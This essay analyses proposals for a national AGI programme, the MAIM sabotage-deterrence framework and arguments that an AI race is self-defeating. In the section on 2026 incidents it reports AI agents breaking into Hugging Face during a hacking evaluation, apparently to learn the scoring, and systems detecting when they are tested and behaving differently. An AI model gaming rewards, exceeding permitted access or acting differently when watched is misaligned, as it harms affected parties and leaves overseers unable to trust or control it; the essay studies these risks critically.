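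The last sign has changed the most. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that those companies would be investing much more if anyone had a convincing plan for AGI. In 2025, four large American technology companies invested an estimated $350 billion or more in AI. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this is substantial evidence that well-informed people believe money can now buy progress. It is weaker evidence that those people are right about AGI, because much of the equipment the companies bought also serves paying customers and could be profitable without AGI.

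Governments have wrongly thought AGI was within reach before. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what Levin and Maas say would now count as AGI, with only a primitive idea of what that would require. They add that even a mistaken belief could start a race, because a government that thinks it can sprint to AGI will expect its rival to reach the same conclusion and may start first to be safe.

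The growth of private spending also changes what a state programme could add. By Levin and Maas's figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peaks, a share equal to about $80 billion a year when they wrote. They expected a national AGI project to be 10 to 100 times larger than existing ones and beyond the means of the private sector. But the four companies together now spend more than four times that amount a year. Ten times their combined spending would be over a tenth of American GDP, which no peacetime Congress is likely to approve. The government could still concentrate resources that companies now divide among themselves and their customers.

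### Chips, power and people

The research institute Epoch AI estimated what such concentration could achieve in *How Big Could an "AI Manhattan Project" Get?* (2025). It assumed the United States would spend the same share of GDP as in Apollo's peak year, which Epoch put at about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion a year. With that budget, a national project could carry out a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and it would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

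The run would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and around 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, the output of about seven large nuclear reactors. Epoch thought the government could find the power if it used its emergency authority to direct generating capacity to the project. The estimate assumes political will and a steady supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could disrupt. It also measures only computation. If AGI needs a discovery that larger training runs do not produce, the country could reach Epoch's figure without achieving AGI.

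Aschenbrenner described the organisation that might use this equipment in "The Project", a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it absurd that the US government would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up. He did not think the programme had to involve outright nationalisation. The companies might work for the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, or the laboratories and cloud providers might form a joint venture with it. Either way, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would pay for chips and power on an enormous scale, and the chain of command would run to the president.

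His reasons were mostly about security and control. He feared Chinese espionage and did not want a chief executive to command a technology that could overpower armies. He also thought that decisions during an intelligence explosion would need the kind of authority that governments have built up around nuclear weapons. His plan was far more ambitious than the one Kuiken described to Axios, in which the Commission's contracts would leave the researchers where they are.

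Secrecy would make it harder to employ many of those researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Some have since become American citizens, but many would have trouble getting a security clearance. Ball asked whether non-citizens at the leading companies could work on the project at all. If they could not, the programme might lose much of its talent at the outset, and some of those people would probably take their skills back to China.

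Levin and Maas point out that computing requires less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics, so a government could run a secret programme by covertly supporting private companies across many sites, without necessarily building a new Los Alamos. This would disrupt the companies less but create more targets for spies. Levin and Maas also warn that sudden changes to immigration, intellectual property or export rules could disrupt other research in universities and industry.

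### One project against several

Whether all this effort should go into a single project is a separate question from how much to spend. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined it in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The main attraction of a single project is that it would have no domestic rival, so it could use a national lead to proceed more cautiously than competing companies can.

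Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging the best American laboratories into a national programme would reduce racing overall. The merger would show how much the government thought was at stake, and China might respond with a programme of its own. The effect on the American lead is also uncertain. A merged project could combine chips and talent, but it would lose the pressure of competition and might become slow and bureaucratic.

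Ball raised a related doubt, citing the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and had not yet chosen to concentrate its chips. If the contest came to depend on state direction, the United States would be competing at something the Chinese government has long practised. This weakens the assumption that centralising favours the side now ahead, though it is not decisive, because export controls still limit how many advanced chips China has to concentrate.

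One heavily guarded site should be easier to protect than half a dozen companies, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies and, as later critics stress, saboteurs. Hadshar and Davidson note that the government could help several companies improve their defences without merging them, so security is a clearer reason for state involvement than for a single project.

The leading companies also have different technical approaches, and Ball asked who would choose between them if the companies merged. He gave the example of data centres. Those that train models can be almost anywhere, but he thought those that run models for users had to be near large cities, and somebody in the Department of Defense might have to decide the right mix. A single project could still pursue several methods at once, as the original Manhattan Project did with uranium enrichment, but its managers would have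 to protect the approaches they did not favour.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralising AGI development, mainly because it would concentrate power in a small group. Their other comparisons are close enough that a different view of that danger could reverse their conclusion. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is imminent, and that domestic racing is the most likely cause of disaster, has a reasonable case for a single project.

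### Other programmes with the same name

Some proposals use the Manhattan Project's name for different purposes. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* in Politico. He wanted the government to bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have them disclose their plans in confidence, and agree on common safety procedures. Researchers would study dangerous systems in secure government data centres cut off from the internet. One of his aims was to prevent an arms race between the companies, so citing him in support of the Commission's race would misrepresent his proposal.

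President Trump's Genesis Mission, which he launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to a national science programme. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It instructs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in a single platform, and to use AI to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced materials. It does not direct anyone to build AGI. It also provided no new money, because a president cannot appropriate funds, and it makes the work subject to what Congress provides.

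The US government became more involved with the AGI companies in the autumn of 2026, though mainly as an overseer. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

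Putting an intelligence chief in that post suggests that the White House now treats superintelligence as a matter of national security, as Aschenbrenner predicted. But under the accord, the companies keep the chips, the researchers and the choice of what to build, and they are still competing with one another.

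## The case that a bid for monopoly invites sabotage

Supporters of an American AGI project usually treat China as a competitor that will try to build faster. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might also stop the American project, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They expect these threats to lead to a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a government that expected sabotage would not bid for dominance.

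### Why a rival would act

*AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, argues that a state close to building superintelligence gives its rivals reason to fear for their survival, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. If the United States kept control, it could overpower China and perhaps disable China's nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, the system could endanger everyone, including China. Chinese leaders could therefore decide to act without first working out whether American safety research was any good.

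Promises from the leader would do little to reassure its rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rivals also could not count on the leader to be careful. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

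They also consider sabotage fairly easy, so a government planning such a project should expect to lose it before completion, even if only one rival is frightened enough to attack. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has no other way to compete. The same reasoning applies to the United States. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article for American readers by two of *Superintelligence Strategy*'s three co-authors, describes a scenario in which China is on the verge of superintelligence and says the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

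The dilemma leaves out the possibility of a system that people control but that is too weak to threaten anyone's survival, so it is convincing only to leaders who expect superintelligence to be decisive.

A government that feared only foreign dominance might sabotage the leader while racing to take its place, whereas one that also feared losing control would have a reason to hold back its own programme. Delaney expects that China would provoke American escalation if it attacked American AI projects while expanding its own, so the standoff is much more likely to last if rivals have both fears.

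### The outcome tree

Hendrycks and colleagues use a branching diagram to show the possible results of an American superintelligence project. They imagine a project based in a desert compound, supplied with chips under the Defense Production Act and openly seeking a strategic monopoly. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's Project than to what the Commission proposed.

They trace one path through the diagram in detail, and the rest of their argument indicates where the others lead:

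- The project may fail to outpace China. Washington would then have alarmed its rival without gaining the lead it wanted.
- If the project does pull ahead, rivals may sabotage it. How dangerous this becomes depends on the method they choose and on how Washington responds.
- If nobody stops the project, it may begin an "intelligence recursion", the authors' term for AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves. People may then lose control. The worst outcome on the tree is "omnicide", the death of everyone.
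- If people keep control, the recursion may still produce neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. This is the path that the authors trace. Global power shifts little, but Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.
- If the recursion does produce superintelligence and people keep control of it, the United States could gain the monopoly it sought, and other countries' fate would depend on its decisions.

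Hendrycks doubts that Washington could get far enough ahead of China to gain a monopoly. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said that the competition had become much closer since people first proposed a Manhattan Project, so nobody could assume that either country would have a substantial lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome, but they give no probabilities for any branch of the tree. It would look the same whether the chance of sabotage were 5 or 95 per cent. The tree shows how the project could fail and that success requires several things to go right in succession, but it cannot show that failure is likely.

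The tree also assumes that China would notice the project, believe that a recursion could succeed, and see the work as a bid for domination. The last assumption depends heavily on Washington's stated aim. If a private company's system disappointed, Beijing would have much less to condemn. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also write that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If those count as bids for monopoly, rivals already have a motive for sabotage. Otherwise, Hendrycks and colleagues need to explain what government direction adds to the threat.

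Delaney offers the probabilities that the paper lacks. He divides the argument into three claims, and his estimate for each assumes that the previous ones are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

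Multiplying the three estimates gives roughly a 25 per cent chance of the standoff that MAIM predicts. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance of the most dangerous combination, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and a six-month delay is a much weaker result than the end of the American project. But the estimates show that someone can find the strategic logic persuasive and still think the standoff will probably not happen.

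### From espionage to war

A state that wanted to stop a rival's project would not have to begin with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the work without revealing that anyone has attacked it.
3. Overt cyberattacks, which the victim can recognise as attacks.
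4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets unconnected with AI.

They compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, and they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. The lower rungs allow a state to delay a project without killing anyone and give the two governments time to negotiate before the conflict grows.

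However, sabotage that nobody notices cannot serve as a warning. If a training run fails and its developers blame a software fault, they will fix it and continue. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of losing the project can deter a state even if it does not know who attacked it, which is reasonable as long as the state suspects sabotage. A government that wants to deter its rival rather than just delay it must therefore reveal some of what it can do, which may help the rival protect itself.

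Hendrycks and Khoja also liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that states will sabotage a technology they fear. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Why the authors think a project cannot protect itself

Deterrence would fail if a state could put its project beyond its rivals' reach. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend a surface data centre against hypersonic missiles, so the obvious alternative is to build underground. They estimate that this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines would be harder, and if the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult.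 Insiders and hackers would remain a danger. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the construction or threaten something else the builder valued.

The cost looks less prohibitive now that four American companies together invest more than that in AI within a couple of years. The delay is a better argument against a bunker, because a country that spends several extra years building one may lose the race it was trying to win. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that defending against every weakness would make a country much less competitive.

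Hendrycks argues that secrecy would be no easier. He told Frazier and colleagues that satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. This is convincing for a single enormous site, but less so for the covert support of existing companies that Levin and Maas described, because those companies' data centres already serve millions of customers. Satellites would reveal little about what the chips were doing, though spies inside the companies might still discover the work.

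### Whether the standoff already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because it requires no treaty, only that governments recognise that AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little encouragement, since their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

The authors have made this claim with varying confidence. The paper says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In Time, the week the paper came out, two of them wrote that they expected it to become the default as nations recognised the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China currently talked in these terms.

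The cautious version is easier to defend. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so a data centre's vulnerability deters its owner only if the owner expects an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect opinion to change as the stakes become clearer, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Governments may well come to see AI this way, but the vulnerability of today's data centres cannot confirm that they will.

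Delaney separates this forecast from the recommendation that states should strengthen MAIM, and someone could accept one and reject the other. A person who fears nuclear winter most might expect sabotage and try to discourage it. Another who thinks researchers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a long pause might welcome some physical attacks, despite the danger, because they would force whoever is ahead to slow down.

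### Keeping sabotage limited

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend strengthening the regime. They want any sabotage to be limited, well informed and hard to mistake for the start of a war, so they say governments should tell each other in advance what they might do and what would provoke them. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without human help, as the main trigger, and they think it would clearly justify disruption. They consider "AGI" too vague to be a useful threshold.

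They do not insist on an exact line, however. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a cyberattack that blacks out a country is sudden and obvious, while a company may automate its research gradually. Two governments could therefore sincerely disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

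Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that data centres should be far from cities. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos and command sites away from large populations, a principle that strategists call city avoidance. If a rival attacked a remote data centre, fewer civilians would be in danger and the victim's government might face less pressure to retaliate. For a similar reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their ability to disrupt AI projects through cyberattacks, which would give those states an alternative to missiles.

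A state also needs to know which data centres it would have to attack. Most run everyday services, and a government that could not tell these from the ones running a recursion might attack too many. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give each side the leverage to demand inspections, similar to the unarmed flights that the Open Skies Treaty allowed over its members' territory. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report whether it was complying without revealing its secrets. States could eventually share an off-switch to stop a dangerous project together.

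The authors also want governments to prevent AI chip smuggling. Deterrence works only on people who care about the consequences, and an extremist group with a large supply of chips might not care about them.

Their most unusual proposal is that states should agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardened its project while refusing to negotiate would confirm its rivals' suspicions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Better protection could therefore make a physical attack more likely.

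Both sides also have to be vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls this arrangement a "Threat of Sabotage", concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and to have enough ability to sabotage them. If American companies became secure while Chinese ones remained exposed, Beijing would lose its deterrent, which would give it a reason to sabotage American projects before they were fully secure.

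This makes cybersecurity awkward. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their models' weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. But Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, damage competitiveness and make the world less stable. A company would have to keep out criminals while leaving a foreign intelligence service able to get in. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that, or how an American president could defend it in public.

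### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power knows that it would be destroyed in return if it attacked. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym largely as an allusion, to draw attention to a shared vulnerability. MAIM would not replace MAD but could operate alongside it. Rivals would resort to sabotage partly because they fear that superintelligence would make their nuclear weapons useless.

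MAIM differs from MAD mainly in what triggers the threatened response. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it acts against a development programme before anyone has used the resulting system as a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, though in the stricter sense it is usually prevention.

MAIM also gives the target state a different reason for restraint. MAD deters by threatening intolerable retaliation even if an attack succeeds, whereas MAIM deters mainly by making the project likely to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the criticism that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation or a way to identify attackers, because it depends on neither. However, a state that ignores the threat may lose only data centres, rather than the cities it could lose under MAD, and critics doubt that this would stop a determined government.

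MAD also gives states a reason to wait. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither gains by firing first, and a leader who receives a doubtful warning can check it before responding. MAIM reverses this incentive, because a state that waits too long may face a finished superintelligence that it can no longer stop. The proposals for inspections and agreed thresholds are meant to give governments enough confidence to wait. Without them, the fear that supports deterrence could also cause a premature attack.

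### The alternatives and the end of the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues defend MAIM partly by rejecting three other strategies. One is a hands-off approach, which would let companies release powerful models without testing them for dangerous uses and sell chips to anyone, including adversaries. Its supporters believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the opposite is true of biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They conclude that the approach would arm terrorists.

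Under a voluntary moratorium, countries would stop AI development when their models showed hazardous abilities, such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that neither side could check whether the other had stopped. Its objection is mainly to the lack of enforcement, since MAIM would also delay superintelligence, using the threat of sabotage to hold states to a limit they would not keep voluntarily.

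The monopoly strategy, which is the Manhattan Project, assumes that China would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk of an American AI escaping control. The authors think China would accept neither. They briefly mention an international version, like the physics laboratory CERN or the 1946 Baruch Plan for placing atomic energy under international control, but they say policymakers have shown less interest in it and do not explain why it would fail. A project that included China would not give China the same reason for sabotage, so their argument against an American monopoly mostly does not apply to this option.

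Their own plan, the Multipolar Strategy, combines MAIM with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with continued economic and military competition, including over robots, drones and chip manufacturing. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily and wanted to direct their rivalry away from the race to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold "for some years", until states move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. Countries would still want more capable AI for medicine and economic growth, and a government that wanted to proceed would have to persuade its rivals not to interfere, which it could do by accepting inspections. As inspections became more reliable, governments would depend less on spying and sabotage. In his conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks suggested that states might permit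 an attempt at superintelligence if it were multilateral or if its builders clearly shared the benefits, but he expected this to come much later.

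## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop an American superintelligence project. Other critics think racing would harm the United States even if no rival stopped the project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) made this case in *The Manhattan Trap* a month after the Commission's recommendation. They accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that those same assumptions make racing too dangerous.

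Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions in the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. The other is that governments put their own survival first, act rationally and understand what superintelligence could do. A country could accept coming second if there were no decisive advantage, and governments would see no reason to hurry if they did not understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman derive from these assumptions three dangers that a racing state would face in turn: war while it is building the system, loss of control once the system works, and a concentration of power at home if the system stays under control.

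Anyone who rejects the argument's assumptions can ignore it, but also gives up the main reason to race. The critique does not apply to people who want only a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman think a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. It therefore applies more to Aschenbrenner and the Commission than to the White House's plan for market share and data centres.

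### War before the finish

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to see an American project as a threat to its existence. They consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all of them:

- The rival might not understand what was at stake. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
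- The United States might hide the project. They think its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers would give it away.
- The rival might expect to win. It would expect this only in a close race, and a close race leaves no time to spend on safety.

The last point is awkward for Aschenbrenner. He wants the United States to have a comfortable lead, but a larger lead gives China more reason to attack before it is too late.

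The point about a rival that does not understand is weaker. In 2024 Aschenbrenner feared only that China would start racing, and a government with that fear might want to get as far ahead as possible while its rival was paying little attention. A public programme named after the Manhattan Project would probably get the rival's attention, while a series of better commercial products might not.

Katzke and Futerman add that a racing country may fund its rival's progress. If Chinese spies can steal the research or the finished model, the United States loses much of its lead. If they cannot, China has more reason to use force. The constant surveillance that comes with strict security may also drive away talented researchers.

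These steps give China a motive to attack, but the same assumptions also give it a reason for caution, because a government that puts survival first would fear American retaliation as well as American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited. They cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is modest evidence, since players in a war game don't face the real consequences of war. The argument shows that a race for a decisive advantage makes war more likely, but not that war is probable.

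Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could lead to war even if no one deliberately attacked an AI project. A race would speed up the development of military AI and shorten the time leaders have to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Undetected cyberattacks could leave one side weaker than it knew, so that both sides entered a confrontation expecting to win. These dangers don't depend on superintelligence, which makes them easier to believe, but it also means that two countries could give up the race to AGI and still face them through ordinary competition in military AI.

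### Losing control of the system

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. But they argue that losing control would be both worse and more likely if the superintelligence gave its builder a decisive advantage. It would be worse because, almost by definition, a system that could defeat every rival's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it.

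Their argument about likelihood starts from the claim that, to give a decisive advantage, the system would have to be far ahead of every other advanced AI as well as every army. Such a gap would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. During a sudden leap, researchers would have little time to find out whether methods that had controlled weaker systems still worked. A race would make this worse by moving people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

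This is a good reason to think that control would be harder in the future that racers imagine than in a slower one, but it does not show how hard. If controlling a superintelligence is fairly easy, the danger could be much greater than in a slower future and still be small. Katzke and Futerman call the probability "high", which is more than the argument supports.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a more general reason to fear haste. If racing doubled the speed of development, each generation of AI would be at the frontier for half as long, so researchers would have half as long to study it, or use it for safety research, before a more capable one replaced it. They would reach every level of capability having done less safety work.

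Supporters of racing can reply that safety research needs advanced AI, both as something to study and eventually as a source of automated researchers, so slowing AI development would delay safety solutions as well as the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that advanced systems are useful for this work, but argue that racing leaves less time for it at each level of capability. The reply would succeed if racing brought safety research enough extra money and computing power to make up for the lost time, but they expect competition to have the opposite effect.

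They also point out that much safety research consists of looking for danger, such as testing whether a model can deceive people or has goals that its designers did not intend. A bad result is useful only if the developer can respond by stopping, an ability that the researcher Joe Carlsmith calls "capability restraint". In his simplified model, development is safe as long as the most capable system stays below the level that its developers know how to handle. They need testing to see when they are close to that level and restraint to avoid crossing it. A country determined to finish first might keep testing but would find it much harder to act on the results.

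In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", a chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that commercial competition is already having this effect. The shorter testing periods he describes result partly from rivalry between companies, so a truce between governments would not necessarily lengthen them.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 26 August.

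METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. It thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, and one from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when this helps them get a reward. Developers train many systems by rewarding success, and a capable system may find a way to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted, a description that fits the July attack well.

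The incident does not show that people permanently lost control. OpenAI identified the agents and moved to contain them, and METR's account of the agents' aim gives no sign that they were seeking lasting power. Nor do the reports establish that the race caused the failure, since a careful developer under less pressure might have made the same mistakes. The incident is better evidence about present safeguards than about how a future superintelligence would behave, but a country that raced would be relying on later versions of those safeguards.

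Rendall and colleagues also note, citing OpenAI's published safety documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model among other work, that advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Good test results are then weaker evidence of how a system will behave in use. Developers therefore have less reason to be confident that a system is safe and would need more time to find out, though this does not mean that the system is secretly hostile.

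Expert opinion leaves the size of the danger very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The question was not limited to superintelligence, and AI that sought power would not necessarily get it. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded that year that nobody could be extremely confident either that such systems posed a large existential risk or that they posed none. The incidents since then make the danger harder to dismiss completely, but they do not establish how likely it is.

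### Power at home

A country that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence would still have to decide who gave the system orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the system could overpower every foreign army, the few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. Racing makes this worse because a secret, hurried project gives legislators and the public little chance to influence how it works. An American victory could therefore destroy liberal democracy, even though protecting it is the usual reason given for beating China.

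One safeguard would be to build an AI that refused illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Katzke and Futerman think this would take work in political philosophy and applied ethics as well as technical research, and they warn that a race may leave too little time for it. They also consider the possibility that no arrangement could make superintelligence compatible with democracy, in which case the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

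The danger to democracy is clearest under Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a single project answers to the president. Several competing companies under strong laws would spread power more widely. But if the first company to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, it might no longer have to obey the law, and competition would then no longer protect democracy.

A supporter of racing could accept all this and still prefer an American victory, because a superintelligence controlled in Washington might preserve democracy, while one controlled by the Chinese Communist Party almost certainly would not extend it. That comparison is fair if one of the two countries is bound to build the system, but much less persuasive if both could refrain.

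A country's interests can also differ from those of its leaders. Katzke and Futerman list disruption of a state's political system among the reasons governments would prefer restraint. But an ambitious leader who expected to control the superintelligence might welcome the extra power. This danger gives citizens a strong reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter the people who decide whether to start one.

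Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that solving the technical problem of control would leave much to do. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- an AI system with the wrong goals takes over;
- people use an obedient system for terrible ends;
- fear of a rival's AI leads to preventive war;
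- many smaller disruptions add up until society breaks down;
- people gradually hand over so much authority to AI systems that they can no longer take it back.

Technical safety research could remove the danger of a takeover by a system with the wrong goals. The other four dangers also need laws, agreements and institutions, which take time however fast the technology develops. The dangers overlap and the paper does not estimate how likely each one is, so it cannot show that catastrophe is likely. It does show why "winning the race" may be misleading, because some of these dangers would remain or even grow after a country had won.

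### Whether the leader would use its lead well

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reduce the danger of losing control by getting further ahead, then using part of its lead to work on safety and reach a settlement. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China refrained from a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to give up part of its advantage, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

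A change of government may make the criticism of the administration out of date, but it will not remove the underlying difficulty. The winners of a race are likely to be the people most willing to put speed first, and the plan requires them to change their priorities when they are most tempted not to. Aschenbrenner is right that a two-year lead would allow more caution than a two-month lead, but his critics doubt that the country would get those two years or use them as he hopes.

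### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Even if both governments agreed that racing was dangerous, each might race because it expected the other to. Many supporters of racing see the situation as what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing make it a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, and races only because it fears the other won't.

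A trust dilemma has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. In either one, neither side would gain by changing course alone. The governments can therefore avoid a race without acting against their own interests, but each needs enough confidence that the other will also hold back.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the point with a table of payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one country gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Under the usual convention of listing the row player's payoff first, the 2 goes to the country that held back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. But their description fits only if the 2 goes to the country that raced. In that case, restraint has the higher expected payoff whenever the rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to hold back. The threshold is this low because they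 chose a very high value for mutual restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma in stages. They begin with the racers' view of the payoffs and revise it as their argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
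| Winning may not give a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the table still shows what each part of the argument contributes. Making mutual racing more dangerous leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because a country would still rather race alone than hold back with its rival. At the next stage, they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a clear trust dilemma only once the benefits of cooperation are added. Their conclusion therefore depends on the two countries gaining something from cooperation besides avoiding the dangers of a race.

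When Katzke and Futerman first account for the dangers of racing, they lower the payoff only for the case where both countries race. But a country racing alone could also lose control of its system, and their argument covers that case too. That risk can make restraint attractive when the rival is holding back, a conclusion they could have reached sooner had they also lowered the payoff for racing alone.

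### RAND's model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one game changes into the other. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the extra danger.

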